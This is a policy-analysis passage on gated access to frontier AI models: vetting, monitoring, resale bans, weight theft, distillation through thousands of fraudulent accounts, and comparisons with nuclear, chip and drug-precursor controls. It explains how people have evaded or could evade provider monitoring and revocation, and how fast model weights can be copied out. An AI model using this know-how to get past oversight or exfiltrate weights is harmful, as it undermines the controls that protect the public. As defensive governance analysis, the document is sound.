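1. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems examine related requests together.
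3. If they detect a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal, and may choose to show OpenAI the conversations as evidence.

By November, OpenAI generally required this system for GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero data retention. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, which customers have to request separately.

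Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system lets companies keep their Claude logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about it, including the largest American banks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring that looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen logins. The alerts go directly to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find the staff to deal with them. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary zero-retention option from customers who misuse the models.

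A company's own security team may judge an alert better than the provider could, because it knows which break-in tests the company has authorised. It is also well placed to catch an employee who is misusing the model. But if the company's managers are dishonest, Anthropic's alerts go to the people Anthropic needs to stop. OpenAI's system handles this case better because OpenAI learns that something is wrong and can close the account. OpenAI can't read the conversations to check for a false alarm, though, so an honest company that wants to clear its name may have to reveal the data it was trying to protect.

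### Resale bans and partner programmes

OpenAI's ban on building Daybreak into products for customers also covers reselling access and relaying other people's requests. The ban protects the vetting process, because a relayed request arrives with the vetted organisation's credentials, whoever wrote it. Relaying would also make monitoring harder, because one account's history would contain requests from many strangers.

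But OpenAI wants to reach organisations that cannot run the models themselves through security vendors, so in June it started a partner programme as an exception to the ban. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that vendors could now use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, from August 2026, lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare among the partners and says they can use either Blue or Red.

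OpenAI says the programme is consistent with the ban because the partner, not the customer, has access to the model. This distinction is clear when a consultant runs the model and hands over a report, but less clear for software. A product that takes in a company's code and returns a list of flaws gives the customer very little control over the model. But if the product has a chat box that passes whatever the customer types to the model, the customer is effectively using the model directly.

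The partner therefore does much of the provider's job. It decides which customers to serve, agrees on which systems to test and reviews the findings. OpenAI says an engagement can include safeguards such as identity checks, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work, but it sets no minimum for all partners in its announcement. A partner with lax standards could give customers it hasn't properly checked much of what Daybreak's vetting is meant to withhold.

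### When a cloud company stands in between

Many businesses use AI models through a cloud company. Anthropic's retention rule still applies to them, but the cloud company may hold the records. Anthropic processes the data when a customer uses Claude directly or through Microsoft's Foundry service. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data, and stored conversations stay in its environment.

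OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock. Customers arrange access with Amazon, so three organisations share enforcement. OpenAI still decides who qualifies, Amazon runs the service, and the customer chooses which employees may use it. One of them may notice suspicious activity that only another has the authority to stop, so they need to agree in advance on who warns whom.

### Losing access

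An individual can lose access to Daybreak Blue without misusing it, by turning off the account protections, removing the last suitable hardware key or moving to a plan that doesn't qualify. After correcting the problem, the user has to reapply, and OpenAI may refuse. If the problem was account security, the user must complete a new identity check before reapplying. Support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain the checks behind the result.

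By August 2026, OpenAI had also withdrawn access from individual Blue accounts affected by a technical fault in its own verification process. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but didn't guarantee approval. In its notice, OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the check.

Revoking access works well for hosted models because the provider can stop answering requests, but the provider cannot take back an attack program that the model has already written. Revocation is therefore more useful the sooner someone notices the misuse, and the April 2026 incident at Anthropic suggests that detection can take a while.

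### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum, outside Project Glasswing, had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release and had used it regularly since (summarised in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

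According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. It had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no sign of a breach beyond that environment or of compromise of its own systems. The details of who got in and what they did come from Bloomberg's source rather than from Anthropic.

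If the account is right, the group got in through a supplier that helped Anthropic develop its models, so it never had to get past customer vetting. Hardware keys and address lists for the approved companies would not have stopped the group unless Anthropic had applied equally strict controls to its contractors.

Monitoring for misuse might not have helped much either, because the group reportedly avoided cybersecurity work and so gave an automated system little to flag. Anthropic would have been more likely to notice the intruders by checking the model's users against a list of authorized users. The harm seems to have been small because the intruders happened to be curious rather than malicious, and not because of the controls.

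### Careless, stolen and dishonest use

There are no public figures on how often these controls fail. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how many approved accounts thieves have taken over, how many users they have removed for misuse, or how long detection took. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved logins stolen from business customers, but it gives no number. The ratings below are therefore judgements based on how each control works.

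| Control | Careless insider | Thief with a stolen login or API key | Dishonest approved user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches that are off by default | Strong | Weak once the project is enabled | None |
| Hardware key | Some, if the user falls for a fake login page | Strong for logins, none for API keys | None |
| Network address list | Strong if someone leaks an API key | Strong for API keys, unless the thief is inside the network | None |
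| Retention and monitoring | Can reveal a mistake afterwards | Good if the thief behaves differently from the owner | The main defence, but uncertain |
| Ban on resale and customer use | Good if staff know the rule | None | Gives grounds for removal |
| Revocation | Stops a mistake from continuing | Limits the damage after detection | Limits the damage after detection |

The controls work best against carelessness because a careless person isn't trying to get around them. They also work fairly well against theft, especially together, because the hardware key protects the login and the address list protects the API key. A thief who takes over an employee's computer after the employee has signed in could defeat both, and the provider would then depend on noticing a change in behaviour.

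A dishonest approved user already has the right key, the right address and an enabled project. Their requests may look the same as an honest colleague's, because an authorised break-in test and a real attack can involve the same steps. The difference is whether the target's owner gave permission, which the provider usually cannot tell from the conversation. The provider could ask for proof, such as a signed agreement naming the systems to be tested, and compare the targets in the logs with that list. OpenAI mentions defined testing scopes for some partner engagements. Under its published conditions, ordinary Daybreak customers are responsible for staying within the approved scope.

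## Diversion of software compared with physical goods

Diversion occurs when a controlled item passes from an authorised holder or use to an unauthorised one. A Daybreak customer who attacks a stranger's network diverts a model to an unauthorised use, and a contractor who lets friends log in diverts it to unauthorised users. Governments have decades of practice at detecting diversion, but mostly of goods that inspectors can count or weigh.

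### Weighing nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. Each nuclear site keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank branch does of its cash. At the end of a period, the operator measures what is there and compares it with the books:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", PB for the stock measured at the beginning of the period, X for additions, Y for removals and PE for the stock measured at the end. If a store begins with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg, it should hold 530 kg. If the operator measures only 528 kg, the MUF is 2 kg. Inspectors check the records and take their own measurements.

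A small gap doesn't prove theft, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA compares gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a loss, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
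| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

A balance can reliably reveal such a loss only if the standard deviation of the measurement error, σ, is small enough. If the errors follow a bell curve and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 1.645σ. A loss must be twice that, 3.29σ, to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. Detecting a loss of 8 kg therefore requires a σ of no more than about 2.4 kg. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% error, σ is 80 kg, and a thief could take more than 30 significant quantities before an annual balance reliably showed the loss. Large plants therefore need more frequent balances, along with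 seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved the material.

### Counting AI chips

AI chips come in whole units with serial numbers, so an inspector who can see them can count them exactly. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but no international agency keeps accounts of them as the IAEA does for plutonium.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, comes close to a nuclear balance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, and that Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Assuming that Megaspeed started with none and sold none on lawfully, the balance is

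MUF = (0 + 136,000 − 0) − 86,000 = 50,000.

The figure doesn't show where the chips went. Some might be in storage, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

Investigating the gap has taken much longer than the IAEA's one-month goal. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials in June 2025, the month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on 16 November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia has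 argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed.

Smugglers can also show an inspector the wrong goods. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million worth of which went on to China. According to the Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, one of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly helped set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had left for China. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Super Micro's co-founder, Wally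 Liaw, denies the charges.

Trade records provide a way to check for diverted chips without site visits. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference would be unusual.

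### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

The estimate combines two approaches. On the export side, Epoch AI added up every publicly alleged case, which gave nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each handled, which gave a median of about 700,000. The two approaches are only partly independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

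Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, so the estimate depends heavily on two cases that courts have not fully examined. It depends even more on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter is detected. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and the estimated total varies eightfold across that range.

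Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the sellers' figures were incomplete and probably unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

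Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations that vary greatly in size. CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S* describes a November 2025 case in which four people allegedly sent about 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments.

### Location checks and new laws

Verifying chips' locations remotely would make dummy servers useless. One method is to send the chip a message that it must sign with a secret key, and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the sender. If the sender is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in Guangzhou, more than 2,500 km away. A dummy server has no key, so it could not reply. However, the check would not show who was using the chip. A smuggler could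 also disconnect the chip, so the exporter would have to treat a missing reply as a warning.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required location checks of some kind. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes a clause that gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require them on covered chips before export. Accounts conflict on whether the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 kept this requirement. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats a congressional press release that lists location verification among the bill's provisions. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee approved the bill 42–0 but chose not to force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch.

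Congress has since moved to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) explains that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker who had to approve the bills did so in early December. The defence act had not yet passed, although Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

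Other proposals are meant to improve the records instead of the chips. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital waybills, so that each chip has a documented route from its first sale, closer to the way nuclear material is accounted for.

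None of these measures would detect a customer who uses the chips where they are. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Counting the chips or checking their location would not have revealed this, because the chips never moved.

The Commerce Department addressed remote use in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, a new rule requires a licence for chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The department also extended its licence requirement to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American-owned companies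 that meet reporting requirements.

### Why a copied model leaves no gap

Someone who steals a chip leaves an empty slot. Someone who copies a model leaves the original where it was. If a developer starts the year with one set of weights, authorises no transfers and finds one set at the end, the nuclear equation gives

MUF = (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0,

whether or not a thief has made a copy. The developer can only detect the copying itself, through access logs or unusual network traffic, or find the copy in someone else's hands.

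Copying is also quick. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8.4 × 10¹² bits, or 1.05 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, the transfer takes

(8.4 × 10¹²) / 10⁹ = 8,400 seconds,

or 2 hours 20 minutes. The IAEA's one-month goal would be far too slow here, because by then the thief could have made any number of further copies.

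A developer can slow the transfer by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, the same file takes nearly ten days, which gives the security team a better chance of noticing. This works because a hosted model sends out mostly text, which takes up very little space compared with the weights.

Once a copy of a model leaks, the developer cannot recall it. Police might seize one computer, but they cannot know whether the owner has already passed the file on. Smuggled chips, by contrast, stay few in number and eventually wear out.

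The number of authorised holders therefore matters much more for weights than for goods. Suppose 50 organisations each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

If 50 organisations each hold a copy of a model and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 92%. A single leak may be enough to supply everyone who wants the model, because it can be copied. If the same organisations each held 1,000 chips, with a 1% chance per year of losing them all, the expected annual loss would be 500 chips out of 50,000, and whoever took the chips would have only those to use or sell.

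Leaks may not be independent. If every holder used the same storage software and leaks happened only when it failed, all 50 might leak in one year and none in most others. A leak-free year would then be more likely than calculated. But shared software also gives an attacker a reason to look for a flaw that would expose all 50 holders.

Models have leaked this way. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

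Hardware still limits what a thief can do with a large model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1.05-terabyte model needs at least 14 of them just to hold its weights. That would stop most individuals, but not a company that can rent servers or a state that has smuggled in hundreds of thousands of chips.

### What hosting lets a provider do

Software can also be much easier to control than any physical product if the developer hosts it and never gives users a copy. If someone diverts an account to another country, the developer can end their access by closing the account.

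A hosting provider also sees far more than an exporter does. It can record the time, account, network address and content of every request, and search those records automatically. To check on Megaspeed, American officials had to visit its site and interview its chief executive, and an inspector in the Super Micro case was allegedly shown dummy equipment. Some customers have negotiated limits on what a hosting provider may keep, but their requests still pass through a system that can block them.

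A provider can end access to a hosted model within hours. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide on the day of the government's order, and it could have cut off a single customer without affecting the others. Nvidia says it refuses to service smuggled servers, but the servers keep running. Chips with a remote off switch would be easier to cut off, although a determined owner would have physical access to the hardware and plenty of time to disable the switch.

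| | Plutonium | AI chips | Downloaded weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a loss shows | In the balance, if it exceeds measurement error | In a count, if the inspector sees the real chips | Not in any inventory | In the record of requests |
| What the diverter gets | The amount taken | The chips taken | The whole model, with unlimited copies | Answers, until the account closes |
| What the owner can do afterwards | Try to recover the material | Refuse service; ask police to seize the chips | Pursue the people responsible | Close the account |

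Downloaded weights are harder to control than chips or plutonium, while hosted models are easier to control, so a general comparison of software with goods can't settle how tightly a model should be held. The main weakness of hosting is that control depends on the weights staying with the provider and on the provider recognising who is really using an account.

### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights has their own copy, as if they had downloaded it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American think tank RAND, defines five security levels, each by the strongest attack that a developer's defences should usually withstand.

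| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on an ordinary operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
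| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for tiered access to the largest models, because the organisations with the hardware to make full use of stolen weights are mostly states and big companies. Anthropic judges that a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities. This suggests that customer vetting is not the weakest point against such an attacker.

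Theft of the weights also removes every control outside them, so a developer that relies on hosting to make up for imperfect separation depends on its security as well as its classifiers.

### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

For most people who want a restricted model, it is easier to open accounts under false names, or buy access from someone who has, than to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes commercial services that resell access to Claude and other leading models in places where the developers don't offer them. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

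These services spread their customers' requests over many accounts, some with the developer and others with cloud companies. When a provider closes one account, the service opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from different customers to make suspicious ones harder to spot.

The great advantage of hosting is that the provider can close an account quickly, but this helps much less against a reseller with thousands of accounts in reserve. The provider has to find the links between accounts, such as a shared payment method or coordinated requests. Anthropic says that resellers most often abused its access routes for students, security researchers and start-ups, and that it has tightened verification for all three. Those routes exist to make access easier for people with little money or no large institution behind them, so the stricter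 checks affect some of the users that a tier is supposed to help.

Reselling access to a vetted tier should be harder than reselling ordinary accounts. A network can invent 20,000 customers for a public model, but to resell a vetted tier it would need at least one organisation that had passed the vetting, and many unrelated requests coming through that organisation would look odd.

### Unauthorised distillation

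Anthropic says three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used such accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
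| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use and coordinating several steps of work |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The individual requests did not look dangerous either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. A student model learns more from this reasoning than from the answer alone.

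Anthropic identified MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anyone with a working account can use each improvement to a hosted model immediately, which is a disadvantage that physical goods don't have.

A distiller pays very little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. If 13 million answers were each 2,000 tokens long, they would cost $390,000 at $15 per million tokens. The distiller would still have to obtain chips to train the student model on them, and the student would probably remain weaker than the parent outside the abilities it copied. But it would have none of the parent's classifiers and might have few of its refusals.

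Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs. This gives Anthropic's account some support, but both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs they cite as evidence. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, citing network addresses, request data that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners.

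It is less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends in significant part on American models, and that chip controls are therefore working better than they appear. Its post gives the number of exchanges but doesn't measure how much they improved any model. To test the claim, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the two. The argument about chips is stronger, because distilling on this scale takes computing power as well as answers.

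Anthropic's countermeasures include classifiers to detect distillation, warnings shared with other developers and cloud companies, and changes that make outputs less useful for training. Such changes to outputs are hard to make without hurting honest customers, because a clear explanation that helps a programmer solve a problem also helps train a student model.

### What a narrow derivative closes and opens

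Making a product narrow can close some of these channels, but only if the model itself is narrow. Classifiers like Fable 5's don't make the model file less valuable to a thief, and neither does fine-tuning a general-purpose model into a medical assistant.

A classifier is more effective against distillation, because a student model can learn only from the answers it gets. If Fable 5 never writes exploits, another model can't learn to write them directly from its outputs, although it can learn a great deal of programming. The outputs of X-ray software that returns only a list of findings would be of very little use for training a model to do anything else.

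A small model trained on a parent model's outputs in one field, or a model that never learned the dangerous material, further reduces the risk from theft, because a thief gets only the knowledge it contains. Its developer can also let customers run it on their own computers without giving them the parent model.

That convenience creates other routes for diversion. A derivative with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes and can be sent over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in 64 seconds. It runs on a single chip, so controls on large shipments of chips don't limit who can use it. A product for hospitals may also have a thousand holders instead of 50. If each has the same 1% yearly chance of a leak, at least one leak in the first year is practically certain (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%).

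The developer should therefore treat a widely installed derivative as public from the start, and judge it by what someone could do with it after retraining it and giving it tools. Retraining reversed the filtering of the protein models so easily that restricting the files to approved laboratories would not have added much protection for long. If a narrow X-ray model with no dangerous capabilities to restore leaked, the harm would fall mainly on its seller.

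Some specialised models are more dangerous than the general-purpose models they derive from. GPT-6 Cyber, for instance, concentrates the abilities that an attacker wants most, so its weights would be a better target for theft than an ordinary model's. Someone with access who wanted to train a copy on its outputs would also get fewer refusals and more useful answers per query. Keeping the model on the developer's servers and limiting access to a short list of users therefore makes more sense than it does for the general-purpose model.

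### When diversion becomes unnecessary

All of these controls depend on an attacker needing this particular model. An attacker may not need it if others develop a similar model independently, as students did when they replicated GPT-2, or if a rival publishes one. Anyone can then download the capability without deceiving a provider or breaking into its computers.

Nuclear controls face this problem less often. A country that wants its own plutonium needs a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium from spent fuel, and both are expensive and hard to hide. Its success also doesn't make plutonium available to everyone else. The nearest equivalent for AI is the large number of chips needed to train a leading model. Smuggled chips therefore matter to software controls even when nobody steals software, because a developer with enough of them can train a comparable model and publish the weights.

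## How other control regimes treat products made from controlled goods

When someone turns a controlled substance or machine into another product, regulators must decide whether the controls still apply. Keeping the controls burdens people who use the product harmlessly, but lifting them creates an uncontrolled supply if the original can be easily recovered from the product. A developer that restricts a parent model and sells products made from it faces the same decision, which regulators have already made for medicines, nuclear material, encryption and AI chips.

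### The exemption for cold medicines

Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are ingredients in cold and sinus medicines and also the main starting materials for methamphetamine. The US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 required companies to record and report their sales of the bulk powder, but it exempted finished tablets and capsules that were legal to sell as medicines. According to *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*, a mid-1990s report by the Drug Enforcement Administration, Congress granted the exemption under strong pressure from the companies that sold these medicines.

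The law's controls did not cover ephedrine powder once it had been pressed into tablets. Within a month of the law's passage, investigators found ephedrine tablets at an illegal laboratory for the first time. A mail-order company in Pittsburgh diverted more than 9,000 pounds (about 4 tonnes) of tablets to a criminal organisation in California. One tablet manufacturer bought about 191 tonnes of the bulk chemicals between January 1994 and May 1995, and investigators concluded that most of it reached traffickers as tablets.

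*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) traces how Congress closed the exemption in stages and how producers switched each time to whatever was still unregulated. The 2005 law, which *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* summarises, extended the controls to pharmacy sales.

| Law | What it brought under control | What it left out |
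|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Bulk powder | Tablets and capsules |
| 1993 | Medicines with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| 1996 | Larger sales of pseudoephedrine medicines | Blister packs |
| 2000 | Sales above 9 grams | Blister packs |
| 2005 | Retail sales, with identity checks and a limit of 9 grams a month | Prescriptions, which a few states later required |

Some of these controls had large effects that later faded. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a mid-1995 government action against precursor supplies. The price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions nearly returned to their old levels within eighteen. If admissions recovered at a steady rate over those eighteen months, the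 action prevented about as many admissions as would have occurred in four and a half months at the earlier rate (½ × 50% × 18).

An earlier study by Cunningham and Liu found similar falls in three western states after the rules of 1989, 1995 and 1997. The largest fall, in 1995, was between 48% and 71%, but the falls had almost completely reversed within 6 to 24 months. In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) accept that precursor rules can affect the market but doubt that they caused the whole of these falls. In 1989, for example, emergency visits involving other drugs also fell, by 25% nationally. They add that the burden on legitimate users may continue after traffickers have adapted.

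The retail restrictions had a more lasting effect on where people made methamphetamine than on how much they used. Thirty-five states passed these restrictions between 2004 and 2006. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that they cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%, but found no significant change in workplace or hospital drug test results and no rise in price. Having fewer laboratories is a benefit in itself because they produce toxic waste. But users seem to have found other suppliers, and imports from Mexico rose around that time. According to the DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment*, most of the methamphetamine in the United States now comes from Mexico, where producers change their methods when a precursor becomes hard to get.

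### A test based on recovery

American law has a more useful test for chemical mixtures, such as dietary supplements made from the ephedra plant. Under a 1993 law, the government may exempt a mixture only if nobody could easily use it to make an illegal drug and the controlled chemical "cannot be readily recovered" from it.

The DEA's *Exemption of Chemical Mixtures Containing the List I Chemicals Ephedrine, N-Methylephedrine, N-Methylpseudoephedrine* (2003) turned this test into a concentration limit. The agency first proposed to exempt mixtures containing up to 2% ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, then raised the limit to 5% after manufacturers objected. At 5%, a trafficker would have to process at least 20 kg of an exempt mixture to get a kilogram of ephedrine, compared with at least 50 kg at 2%. The agency also exempted harvested plants at any concentration, as long as nobody had extracted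 or concentrated the chemical. A manufacturer could apply for an individual exemption for a product over the limit by showing that the product passed the legal test.

The 5% exemption lasted four years. In 2004, the FDA banned ephedra supplements as unsafe; the DEA's rule had expressly not addressed safety. The ban removed much of the legitimate demand for the raw material, but import requests rose, and investigators seized some of the material at illegal laboratories. Under the DEA's *Elimination of Exemptions for Chemical Mixtures Containing the List I Chemicals Ephedrine* (2007), companies can still sell such mixtures but must register, keep records and file reports whatever the concentration.

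Some drug makers have changed their pseudoephedrine tablets to make the drug harder to extract. The Pink Sheet's *Tamper-Resistant Pseudoephedrine Sparks Pharmacies’ Interest* reports that a pharmacy chain in Ohio and West Virginia began stocking one such product, and that the DEA told the maker of another not to call it extraction-proof. Developers of filtered models should be equally careful in their claims, since a model that resists a known method of recovering restricted capabilities may still be vulnerable to a better one.

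A medical assistant built on a chatbot resembles the medicines that Congress exempted in 1988. Both still contain the dangerous ingredient, and the label does not stop anyone from extracting it. The 2007 decision also suggests that demand for a narrow product is a warning sign for developers when it exceeds any plausible need for the product's stated purpose.

The analogy is weaker for quantity limits. Traffickers use up the tablets they buy, so a limit of 9 grams a month restricts how much they can make, but someone who downloads a model needs only one copy. The closest equivalent to the pharmacy's limit is a cap on queries to a hosted model, and buyers can get around either limit by using several names.

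### When nuclear safeguards end

The IAEA does not have to track civilian nuclear material for ever. Paragraph 11 of INFCIRC/153, the document on which its agreements with countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are based, allows safeguards to end when the agency determines that one of the following is true:

- someone has consumed the material;
- someone has diluted it so much that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards;
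- it has become "practicably irrecoverable".

This lets inspectors focus on material that could still contribute to a weapon. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018) keeps the wording and repeats all the grounds for ending safeguards.

Paragraph 11 gives no concentration or cost at which recovery stops being practicable. *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards for Materials Characterized*, by two IAEA officials, Fattah and Khlebnikov, therefore sets out technical criteria for material that plants measure and then discard. But paragraph 11 does avoid two mistakes in the American exemption for medicines. The outcome depends on the material's condition, regardless of what its owner intends to do with it, and the owner cannot declare the material harmless, because the IAEA makes the decision.

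Few AI derivatives would pass a test that requires the controlled material to have been consumed or diluted. Making a derivative leaves the parent model intact. Dilution makes plutonium hard to recover because collecting it from tonnes of waste takes great effort, but a model trained on virology is no worse at it for also being trained on cookery and tax law, and a user can get the virology with one question.

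The outcome therefore depends on whether the capability is practicably irrecoverable. Fable 5 would fail this test because its weights still contain all of Mythos 5's capabilities. The largest filtered protein model would also fail, since retraining it cost less than $80. A filtered language model is harder to judge, because the computing is cheap but an attacker might struggle to find or produce the right text. An X-ray model trained from scratch on images alone would pass easily because it has no dangerous capability to recover.

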